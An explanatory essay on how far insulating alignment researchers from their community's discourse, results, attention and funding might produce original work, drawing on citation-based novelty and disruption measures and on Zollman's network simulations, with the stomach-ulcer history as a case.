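# How much insulation from community discourse produces original alignment research

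## Alignment research, its community and what insulation means

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers the regulations, standards and company procedures that guard against harm from AI. An alignment researcher might look inside a language model for signs that it is misleading its users, or work out how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that such work is hard to judge because researchers have to show that something will not happen, under conditions nobody has tested, with a system that may behave well only because it is being evaluated. Evidence for such claims is thin, so researchers rely more on what their colleagues think.

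Alignment researchers share websites, training programmes, offices, funders and a few leading figures. Their community discourse consists of the posts, comments, talks and conversations in which they share and judge ideas. It helps them learn from one another, but it may also make their ideas more alike. One possible remedy is insulation, which means reducing a researcher's exposure to other researchers' results, opinions, attention or funding preferences. Whether it helps depends a good deal on which of these a researcher cuts off and what the community is already like.

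### Where alignment researchers meet

The field grew up largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a university centre for the subject in 2016, but the AI professor David Krueger told the journalist Celia Ford, for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. People who cared about the problem built their own places to discuss it.

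The best known of these is LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of an interest in human rationality. In 2018 its team launched a more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, which runs on the same database. According to the Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, between 50 and 100 members could post there without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living does not qualify a person for membership, "even if you are doing really great work". An invitation is likely only once several members are excited by the candidate's work. Everyone else can submit posts for review, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes them.

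In practice, membership of the Alignment Forum has depended on the team's judgement and on whom it knows. In an older thread, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator said that one way in was to be known to the moderator for good alignment work, and another was to attend an event whose guests the team thought should be members. Replying to a later complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the team said it almost never invites people whom it does not already trust or who lack a long record of contributions. This keeps the discussion readable, but it also makes a newcomer's standing depend on the opinion of people who already have standing, and the field offers few other ways to gain it. The organisers of a planned journal, *An Alignment Journal*, describe peer review in alignment as particularly fragmented, with existing journals and conferences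 serving only some parts of the field.

Many newcomers enter the field through MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its *Summer 2026* announcement lists 120 fellows, 100 mentors and hosts including Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofits Redwood Research and ARC. Fellows get a $19,200 stipend, computing time, and free housing and food. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. A good share of alignment researchers have therefore spent their first months of research living among other newcomers and working on a project with an established mentor.

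After training, people tend to go to the safety teams of AI companies or to nonprofits. Companies offer salaries and access to the newest models, but a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. Nonprofits such as Redwood and Apollo Research do not face that pressure but depend on donors.

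The largest of those donors is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its spending on technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it projects over $1 billion for 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). One grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million. Fewer people also decide on each grant now, since a typical one needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

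*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists three funders besides Coefficient Giving, including the UK's AI Security Institute. But separate funders can share a weakness. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of several large private donors depends on AI, so that a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt them all at once.

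Sociologists would recognise all this as a single community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another and share values and ways of producing knowledge. The founders of the Alignment Forum wanted something close to this. They wrote in their FAQ that improving communication between researchers was one of the best ways to help a young field that had not yet settled on its methods. The case for insulation starts from the suspicion that they connected researchers too closely.

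### Four things to be insulated from

A researcher who reads every alignment paper on the day it appears but never opens a comment thread is fully exposed to other people's results and largely insulated from their opinions. She knows what an experiment found, but not whether the field found it exciting. If she read only the comments and skipped the papers, she would know which ideas were respected without knowing why. This would probably lead to deference, which means adopting a view because others hold it, without having assessed the reasons.

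Attention and status are another separate matter. Suppose Mara keeps to her papers but posts her own work on LessWrong under her real name and checks the votes every hour. She never reads the commenters' arguments, but she soon learns which topics get upvotes. She could remove the pull toward those topics by publishing under a pseudonym or by not checking the votes, and neither would change her exposure to results.

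Insulation also depends on how a researcher is funded. On a one-year grant, Mara has to think each autumn about what a grantmaker will want to renew. With a permanent university post, she would have to think about this much less, if at all. A job on a company's safety team would also free her from grantmakers, but her employer would have its own preferences. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs ARC, told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial demands in those years, and that staying insulated is probably harder now.

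The four can be separated, but never completely, so insulation is a matter of degree. The papers Mara reads exist because somebody thought the topic was worth a year of work and somebody else paid for it, so opinions and funders' preferences still reach her in weaker form through the results. A blanket recommendation to "get away from the community" combines changes that could easily have opposite effects, since cutting out comments might free a researcher to think, while cutting out papers might leave her repeating old mistakes.

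### Insulated people and insulated communities

Insulation can apply to a person within a research community or to the community as a whole. Insulating a person reduces their contact with colleagues in the same field. This might produce variety, because people who hear less from their colleagues have more chance to develop different ideas. Insulating the whole community reduces everyone's contact with outsiders, often while increasing contact among members. It cuts the group off from ideas and criticism it would not have come up with by itself.

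Alignment may have too little of the first and too much of the second. The evidence for this is suggestive and a bit uneven.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied one boundary of the field, between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers in this sense study present harms, such as biased or unaccountable systems. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They classified a paper with only safety terms as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They then labeled each author based on all of that author's papers. Among authors with more than one paper in the set, 83.1% of coauthor links joined two people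 with the same label.

That figure needs careful interpretation. Among links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% stayed within safety; for ethics the share was 68.2%. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the count covers only two groups, but random pairing would then already put about half of all links within a group. And 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, so the calculation must either omit them or assign each of them to a side. Either way, it hides the people who work across the divide.

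The study also found that the best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. This is only weak evidence that a few go-betweens hold the two fields together, because the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. A better sign of real separation is that five steps along the network connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, though this suggests a more modest separation than the 88.1% figure does.

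Co-authorship also misses influence between people who read and argue with each other but never write a paper together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which ideas may still cross. They studied conference papers, which leaves out forum posts, preprints and company reports, where much alignment work appears. The study also does not compare how original the insular and well-connected authors were.

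Ford's reporting in Transformer describes some of the ties that a co-authorship network misses. Ford describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings and colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. One example of these overlapping ties is METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models. It began as a project of ARC, its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of the funder Coefficient Giving. ARC's founder once worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder, as the article discloses. Since the article criticises the circle around that funder, the tie seems more likely to have softened the account than sharpened it.

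Ford acknowledges that insularity has real advantages. One is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then there are newer models. Insularity also makes vetting easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently picked members for a new team, found people he already knew far easier to assess than a stranger from the internet. That trust also lets people share half-finished work. These advantages matter to people in a small field who believe they may have only a few years, and a researcher who cuts herself off from the community to avoid groupthink loses them too.

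Insulation mainly harms the quality of scrutiny. Ford reports that researchers in natural language processing have expressed frustration with newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, who tend to reinvent existing methods. When Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A pilot study by Navaie also suggests that scrutiny is limited. None of the ten alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. But only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the statistical upper limit on the true share of papers citing such a check is 28%. Independent checks could also come from a second team inside the community,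 so their absence is at best an indirect sign of isolation from outsiders.

Several of Transformer's readers thought this picture was out of date. One noted that most MATS fellows publish at a main machine learning conference. The same reader said the UK's AI Security Institute had worked hard to bring in traditional academics, and that a £15 million grant round drew so many applicants that the institute could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another doubted that academia would come out ahead in a fair comparison, and thought alignment's organisations and research agendas were very varied. These are article comments without supporting data, but they are a useful corrective. The field is probably less isolated from outside researchers than it was when Krueger asked his question, though nothing in the replies suggests that people within it now hear less from one another.

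### Exploration and exploitation

The usual reason to care whether researchers agree about what to work on is the trade-off between exploitation, which means using the option that now looks best, and exploration, which means trying an uncertain option to learn about it. Suppose an established method yields a useful result in one year out of four. An untried method has a one in ten chance of being twice as good and is otherwise worthless, and a year's work is enough to find out which. A researcher who spends the year on the untried method can expect to lose 0.2 of a result (0.25 minus 0.1 × 0.5). If nine more years remain, the chance of switching to a better method adds 0.1 × 0.25 × 9, or about 0.23 results, to that researcher's expected output, which barely exceeds the loss. If only one more year remains, it adds 0.025, which is far less than the loss. If twenty researchers hear the outcome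 and switch when the method works, the expected gain from the same year of exploring is 4.5 results over nine years, or 0.5 over one.

Researchers who explore new directions bear the losses alone but share the gains with everyone, so those who look after their own careers will explore less than the field needs. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and funding in AI safety favour unambitious projects, and that people who take risks on directions that fail get neither money nor credit. A commenter fairly replied that ambitious directions also take up people who could have worked on something else.

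In the example, insulation can help or harm, depending on its kind. If all twenty researchers accept the prevailing opinion that the untried method is hopeless, which is right nine times in ten, nobody tests it. Someone who never heard that opinion might. But if that person is so cut off that the other nineteen never learn the outcome, the expected value to the field of a year of exploring falls from 4.5 results to 0.23. It is largely an empirical question how much contact, and of which kind, a researcher can give up before the loss of other people's results and corrections outweighs the gain in variety. Alignment research has hardly any measurements that bear on this question, and most of the evidence comes from other sciences.

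## What counts as original research and how it is measured

Original research can mean ideas nobody has had before, ideas people worked out for themselves, or ideas that change what other researchers do. Insulation might help with one of these but not the others.

Novelty is how unusual a work's content or combination of sources is when it appears. It is fixed at publication, as Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) point out in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, whereas impact depends on how other researchers receive the work. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) defines impact as how much a work influences later inquiry, which researchers usually estimate by counting citations. Disruption is a kind of influence in which a work replaces the sources it builds on, so that later researchers stop going back to them. Correctness is whether a work's claims are true, and a work can be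 novel, influential or disruptive without being correct.

Originality is harder to define. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which tests automated judgements of research ideas, notes that people often use the word interchangeably with "novelty". But it helps to use "original" only to describe where an idea came from. A researcher is original when she works an idea out herself instead of taking it from someone else.

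### Four awkward cases

Suppose Mara stops reading the literature, works out a way to test whether a model is hiding something, and then finds the same test in a paper from 2019. Her idea was original but not novel. Insulation from other people's results makes this more likely, since she can't deliberately avoid repeating work she hasn't read. Her work still has some value, because a result that two people reach independently is a little more credible. When two people reach a result at nearly the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, it seems fair to call both works novel. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) suggests that such coincidences may be common.

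Suppose Mara proposes that models plan all their deceptions in one particular layer, and experiments show that they don't. Her idea is novel and original, but false. It could still have an impact, good or bad, if a dozen people spend a year working on it.

An old idea applied to a new problem usually counts as novel. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) gives the example of valproic acid, which doctors had long used to treat epilepsy and bipolar disorder without knowing how it worked. In 2001 Peter Klein and colleagues connected published findings about the drug with published findings about an enzyme that switches genes off, and showed that the drug blocks the enzyme. This also suggested a possible treatment for cancer.

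Heterodox research rests on assumptions or methods that most of the field does not share, but it is not always novel. A researcher who has defended the same minority position with the same arguments since 2015 does heterodox work. He may be right, and he may have thought of the position himself, but his latest paper is not novel, because novelty depends on how a view differs from everything that came before. A view is heterodox if it differs from what colleagues think now, so a field could contain plenty of disagreement and still produce few new ideas.

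### Unusual sources and unusual texts

The best-known measure of novelty starts from a paper's reference list. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied it to 17.9 million papers. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and counted how often papers cited two given journals together. Two very large journals will often meet by accident, so they also reshuffled the citations by computer, keeping the number and timing of each paper's citations the same, and counted how often the pair turned up then. Each pair gets a z-score:

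z = (actual count − average count after reshuffling) ÷ standard deviation of the reshuffled counts

A positive score means papers cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, so citing it with *Life Sciences* was unusual.

A paper that cites twenty journals has 190 journal pairs. Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper's pair scores with two numbers. The median shows how conventional its typical pair is. The 10th percentile, the score below which a tenth of the pairs fall, shows whether the paper also contains a few unusual ones. They called a paper conventional if its median was in the upper half of all papers' medians, and said it had an unusual tail if its 10th percentile was below zero.

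They then looked for hits, meaning papers in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. Only 6.7% of papers had mostly conventional pairs and an unusual tail, and 9.11% of those were hits. The rate was 5.82% for mostly conventional papers without the tail, 5.33% for papers with the tail but without mostly conventional pairs, and 2.05% for papers with neither. The pattern looks solid, since Ke and colleagues reproduced it in a different database of almost 38 million papers.

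Papers with unusual sources did best when they otherwise drew on the same literature as everyone else, and a researcher who has stopped reading that literature would struggle to write one. This is mild evidence against ignoring one's field as a way to become original. But doing well here means being cited often, and a paper with familiar sources already has an audience, so some of its advantage may come from being easier to notice.

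Uzzi's measure rewards rare combinations of cited journals, which can stay rare for decades. A dissenter who keeps citing the same odd pair of journals scores as unusual every time, as long as few others cite that pair. Other measures count only the first appearance of a combination, so the dissenter gets credit once. Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026) discuss both kinds in *Beyond Pairwise Distance*.

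First-ever measures often use terms instead of journals. This is fairly easy in biomedicine, because the US National Institutes of Health assigns standard subject terms to papers. A paper with ten terms, about the average, has 45 pairs. One method is to look up each pair in all earlier literature and calculate the share of pairs that have never appeared together before. If nine of the 45 are new, the paper scores 0.2.

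Measuring concepts in pairs can hide how far apart a paper's ideas are as a whole. Xiang and colleagues give an example with two papers of four concepts each. In the first, the six distances between concepts are 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5; in the second, all six are 3. The average is 3 in both, but the shortest route through all four concepts is 5 in the first paper (1 + 3 + 1) and 9 in the second, so the second connects more scattered ideas. On 27 million biomedical papers, the length of this route identified Nobel Prize papers and papers recommended by experts better than averages or percentiles of the pairwise distances did. Counting new words and word combinations worked even better for the Nobel papers, probably because standard subject terms often miss newly named concepts.

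A third approach compares whole texts. Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, used language models to turn 105,082 economics papers into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. Wu then measured how far each paper was from earlier papers and how fast the research around it was changing. Papers in fast-changing areas collected more citations, while papers far from earlier work were more likely to be disruptive. The two measures were negatively correlated, so papers in fast-changing areas tended to be closer to earlier work.

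### The disruption index

To calculate the disruption index of a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups. Nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. Nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. Nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) ÷ (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

which runs from −1 to +1. If six later papers cite only Mara's paper, two cite it along with her sources, and twelve cite only her sources, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 20, or 0.2.

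*Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) revisited a survey in which twenty scientists had nominated disruptive papers and papers that developed existing knowledge. The disruptive papers had an average disruption score of 0.21, which put them in the top 1% of 41 million papers, while the others averaged −0.011.

A paper can be disruptive without citing unusual sources. Li and colleagues give the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of modern computing. It had seven references, all works that a young logician would be expected to cite, and Uzzi's method would class it as conventional. Across 41 million papers, Li and colleagues found that unusual sources and disruption were negatively correlated, while Wu found that unusual texts and disruption tended to occur together. Both results can be right, since Turing's paper had ordinary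 sources and extraordinary content, though Wu studied only economics. A study's conclusion about what makes science "innovative" can therefore depend on which measure it uses.

The index also has technical problems, including how it scores rediscoveries. Suppose two teams publish the same breakthrough, and every later paper cites both of them and nothing older. Both papers score 1. If the second paper had cited the first, every later paper would cite both the second paper and one of its references. Those later papers would move from Nᵢ to Nⱼ, and the second paper's score would drop to −1. Kim and colleagues describe this case and found that it matters in practice. They examined the ten landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with their own text-like measure of the citation network, and all ten involved simultaneous discoveries or a discovery that its authors had split between two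 papers.

Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, ran a broader test of whether eight versions of the index could distinguish honoured papers, such as those behind Nobel Prizes, from 10.7 million others. They calculated how often a random honoured paper outscored a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The original index averaged 0.47, and plain citation counts averaged 0.95. One variant, which counts a later paper in Nⱼ only if it cites at least five of the references, averaged 0.81. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, had already found more support for that variant than for the original. But in the 2026 test, none of the eight versions both beat chance on every set of honoured papers and added anything useful to citation counts.

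Li and colleagues got a much better result, 0.83, from their survey, but they had the easier task of comparing papers that experts had chosen as clear examples of each type. Prizewinning papers also need not be disruptive, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Larregue and Gingras (2026) go further in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They think researchers should stop trying to infer breakthroughs from citation patterns and first decide what they mean by innovation. That seems a bit too strong, given the survey. Still, a difference in disruption scores between two groups of papers is only weak evidence that they differ in originality, especially as the original index tends to fall when reference lists get longer.

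### Novel work takes longer to catch on

Wang and colleagues followed 661,643 research articles from 2001 for fifteen years. They looked in each article for pairs of cited journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant parts of the literature. They called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its subject. About 89% of articles had no new pairs. The valproic acid paper had nine new pairs out of 861.

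Highly novel articles had 57% higher odds than articles with no new pairs of ending up among the most cited 1%, but also 15% higher odds of landing in the least cited tenth rather than the middle. In the first two years they were less likely than ordinary articles to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Much of their eventual recognition came from other fields, where their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher. They never gained a significant advantage in their own field.

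Highly novel articles also appeared in less prominent journals, with impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited) about 17% lower than those for comparable articles. But before Wang and colleagues adjusted for field, number of authors and similar differences, the novel articles were in journals with higher impact factors. They also counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. This excludes ideas that nobody took up, so novel work as a whole may do worse than their figures suggest.

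The Scientist's *The myth of delayed recognition*, which drew on 450,000 articles indexed in 1980, argues that papers are rarely almost uncited for five years and then become famous. The slow start of a novel paper is much milder than that, but it matters to anyone judging the work early. Mara's one-year grant would end well before citations could show whether an unusual project had succeeded.

### Is originality scarcer than correctness?

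Researchers have limited time, so thinking of new ideas competes with making sure they are true. In *Originality vs. Correctness*, a dialogue on LessWrong, a mathematician who writes as Alkjash says he cares less and less about being right and more about being original. He argues that, at least in mathematics and the hard sciences, getting the first person to think of a truth is harder than getting everyone else to agree once somebody knows it. He therefore thinks individual researchers should worry less about correctness, leave it to the community, and concentrate on producing ideas worth checking.

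The other speaker, the LessWrong developer Oliver Habryka, replied that this was a mathematician's view. He said a physicist might spend 20% of her time on a hypothesis thinking it up and 80% designing and running the experiment. Checking the hypothesis takes so much background knowledge that she can't easily hand the work to someone else. Alkjash agreed with most of this but still thought that progress in many fields depends on someone writing down the right hypothesis.

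The disagreement is largely about how long it takes to check an idea. Suppose one new idea in twenty is true. If checking an idea takes a day, a researcher can check twenty in a month and should find about one that is true, and the field will soon run short of ideas. If checking takes a year, twenty ideas will fill half her career, and another twenty are of little use to her unless she can tell which are more promising.

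Alignment contains both situations. Some of it is mathematics, where a proof settles the question. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models, which another team can often repeat in days or weeks if it has the computing power and access. The most important claims are about whether a method will still work on a system more capable than its supervisors. These are harder to check than claims in physics, because nobody can yet run the decisive experiment. Even when checks are possible, they do not always happen, as Navaie's small sample of papers without outside replications suggests. On balance, alignment researchers are closer to Habryka's physicist than to Alkjash's mathematician, so insulation that produces more ideas but fewer people able to check them could easily leave the field worse off.

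However, when ideas are hard to check, nobody has checked the prevailing view very thoroughly either. A researcher who gives up her own line of thought because the field disagrees may be swapping one untested idea for another. One commenter on the dialogue sensibly proposed that researchers be just correct enough that their ideas are easy to fix later, and as original as possible within that limit.

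Habryka's second reason for putting correctness first was his belief that institutions compete to recruit clever young people, who then absorb the beliefs of whichever group they join. Alkjash's defence was to take part in both academia and LessWrong, since "it is hard to be captured by two cults at the same time." This is a form of insulation from opinion that does not require less contact with anyone. Habryka was partly persuaded, but he worried that people who live between two sets of values feel like outsiders in both and find it harder to act with conviction. Alkjash thought many people could manage it.

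### Why the measures fit alignment poorly

Measures based on pairs of journals suit fields that publish mainly in journals. When Ke and colleagues calculated novelty, they counted only references to journal articles, which excluded about 10% of references across science. In alignment, the excluded share would probably be far greater. If Mara's paper cites fourteen preprints, nine conference papers, five forum posts and two journal articles, Uzzi's method could use only one pair. Treating LessWrong as a journal would not help much, because a post on decision theory and a post on the inner workings of language models would then count as the same source.

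The disruption index is unstable when a work has few citations. Suppose four later papers cite a work, three of them cite none of its references, one cites at least one of them, and no other paper cites those references. The index is 0.5. If one of the three had also cited one of the work's references, the index would be 0. Forum writers also often mention an idea by name without a formal citation, so the index misses some influence. And if novel work takes four years or more to be recognized, a fair test in December 2026 could only include work from 2022 or earlier, which leaves out most research on current models.

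The measures are also hard to test in alignment. Xiang, Zhou and Kim could all check whether a score picked out Nobel Prize papers, but alignment has no comparable list of proven successes, partly because success often means that some harm did not occur. Forum votes and researchers' own rankings are available, but they reflect the community's opinions. If the worry is that those opinions are too alike, they are a poor standard for judging the work of people who stayed away from them.

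Comparing texts is probably the most promising approach, since it needs no citations and works as well on a forum post as on a journal article. But it has a serious weakness for studying insulation, because someone who works alone tends to invent her own vocabulary, and an old idea in new words may look further from the literature than it is. Someone who knows the older work still has to read the new text to tell whether its idea is new or only renamed.

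## Models in which researchers do better by communicating less

Nobody knows yet which alignment ideas are right, so it is hard to test whether researchers who keep to themselves have better ones. Computer simulations avoid this problem because the programmer decides in advance which idea is right, then counts how often a group of simulated researchers comes to agree on it. In the best-known simulations, groups sometimes settle on the right idea more often when their members see fewer of one another's results.

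These models are mostly about insulation from results, and they measure accuracy, not originality. Every idea is available from the start, but researchers may or may not work on an unpopular one long enough to find out that it is good. A field also needs this persistence, because an original idea is of little use if everyone drops it after one bad result.

### Zollman's model

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A group of researchers has two options, such as two treatments for a disease. Option A is established, and everyone knows it works half the time. Option B is new, and the researchers don't know whether it works slightly more or slightly less often than A. In the simulation, B works more often.

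Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who think B is probably better test it, and the rest use A. They all then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to. They learn nothing from using A, because they already know how well it works. So if everyone gives up on B at the same time, they get no more evidence about it, and the group stays with A permanently.

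The researchers update by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if B is better ÷ probability of the result if B is worse)

This example uses a bigger difference than Zollman did, to make the numbers clearer. Mara is 70% sure that B works 60% of the time rather than 40%, so her odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. She tries B ten times and it works four times. Each success multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.6. Four of the failures cancel the four successes, and the other two multiply her odds by (0.4 ÷ 0.6)², or 0.44. That brings her odds to 1.04, so she is about 51% sure of B and keeps testing it. If she also sees a neighbour's equally unlucky result, her odds fall to 0.46, so she is about 32% sure and stops testing it.

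Mara reasons correctly in both cases, and her bad luck isn't unusual. Ten trials of a treatment that works 60% of the time will produce four or fewer successes about one time in six. The problem is that she immediately acts on her new belief by giving up the only activity that could correct it.

Zollman gives an example of the same thing happening to a whole group. Four researchers are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% sure that a new treatment is better. The two who are more than 50% sure test it, and both get mildly discouraging results, which would happen 16% of the time even though the treatment is better. Once all four have seen both results, the most confident is only 46% sure, and nobody tests the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, she would have been about 56% sure and run another experiment.

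Zollman compared three networks to find out how much the pattern of links matters. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of the two people beside them. The wheel is a cycle in which one researcher also has a link to everyone else. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. The three networks differ in network density, the share of possible links that exist. A cycle of ten people has 10 of its 45 possible links, or 22%, and a complete network has all of them.

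Zollman ran each network 10,000 times at each of several small sizes. A run ended when everyone had dropped B or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that B was better. The cycle reached the right answer most often, then the wheel, then the complete network. But the complete network took far fewer rounds when it succeeded.

He then tried every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, density predicted success better than any other common statistic, and sparser networks were more successful. Concentrating the links in a few people did not affect accuracy. The person at the centre of a wheel therefore seems to do harm by adding links, not by being more central than everyone else.

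Dense networks err more often because a run of misleading results reaches everyone at once. When tests of B gave poor results, about four times as many people switched away from B in a complete network of six as in the most accurate network of that size. When only one person was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. In a sparse network, people who missed the bad results keep testing B, and their later results can lead the others to return to it.

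Zollman later called this transient diversity, meaning that researchers pursue a variety of approaches long enough to test them and then come to agree. But a sparse network also slows the spread of useful results. Among the networks he tried, those where researchers found the right answer more often usually took longer to reach it.

Sparse networks also take longer to agree when there is no accuracy to gain. If A really is better, every network eventually settles on it, but the sparse ones spend longer on B. In a field where nine new methods out of ten are worse than the old one, communicating less would therefore slow agreement in all ten cases and improve accuracy in only one. That could still be worthwhile if the tenth method is important enough, but the model can't show whether it is.

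### The history of stomach ulcers

In 2010 Zollman gave the real example of stomach ulcers, for which, as he tells it, doctors in the early twentieth century had two serious explanations, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, using a stain that does not show spiral bacteria well, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation and worked on acid for about three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease. Zollman thinks nobody behaved badly, and that the mistake lasted because "Palmer's study was too influential."

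The historical evidence for this story, which philosophers repeated for years, is poor. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years just before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" or a word containing it appeared in 145. Most researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis by then, so Palmer's study can hardly have been the reason.

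Radomski and colleagues describe other reasons why the idea lost support. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons were successfully treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid. A rise in ulcers among soldiers during the Second World War also drew attention to stress. By then many doctors thought ulcers had several causes, so unlike the people in Zollman's model, they were not choosing between two options.

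The study covers only journals in English. It begins in 1943, so it can't show exactly when or why the bacterial idea declined. Citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. The failed attempts to reproduce early findings might fit Zollman's account a little better than Palmer's study does, since they discredited a true idea by testing poor versions of it. But nobody has shown that they discredited it because too many people heard about them.

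Even if Palmer had been decisive, the case would fit the model badly. In the model, misleading results come from bad luck, and more trials usually correct them. Palmer's error came from his method, so a second team working in complete isolation with the same stain would probably have repeated it. Correcting it required someone who knew about stains, and Freedberg and Barron had already pointed out the problem in a paper that Palmer cited. Radomski and colleagues argue that when a flawed study spreads widely, more people also have a chance to notice the flaw.

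A replacement example of Zollman's effect is hard to find. Scientists would need to have abandoned the better theory mainly because misleading results spread too well. Geologists long rejected continental drift, but Radomski and colleagues do not think the spread of misleading results was the main reason. More often, some researchers hold out and argue with the rest, which keeps both theories under consideration. Zollman's effect could still happen, but there is no convincing historical case of it so far.

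### How narrow the benefit is

Zollman believed that the cycle would beat the complete network whatever numbers he put into the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this. In Zollman's simulations, B worked 50.1% of the time, and each researcher tried it 1,000 times per round. Rosenstock et al. varied B's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the group from 4 to 100. For each combination, they ran at least 10,000 simulations and compared the cycle with the complete network.

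With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and it vanished when B worked 52.5% of the time or more. This is because seeing more results can only help once most of them point the right way. In this model, a batch of 1,000 trials counts against B if it contains fewer than 500 successes. A quick calculation shows that this happens to about 46% of batches when B works 50.1% of the time, about 25% when it works 51% of the time, and about 5% when it works 52.5% of the time.

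Larger groups gain little from communicating less, for a similar reason. With 100 researchers and B back at 50.1%, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, a difference of less than one percentage point. But the complete network took an average of 20 rounds to agree, while the cycle took 1,977, or nearly 165 years if each round lasted a month.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparser communication helps only when there are few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal options. They never saw the complete network do better than the cycle in this model, so the effect may persist outside those conditions at a size too small to detect. But they found it odd to recommend that researchers share less just when good data are hardest to come by. Small, frequent updates cause the harm, so a group that waits for larger batches of data before changing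 its mind avoids much of it and can still share everything.

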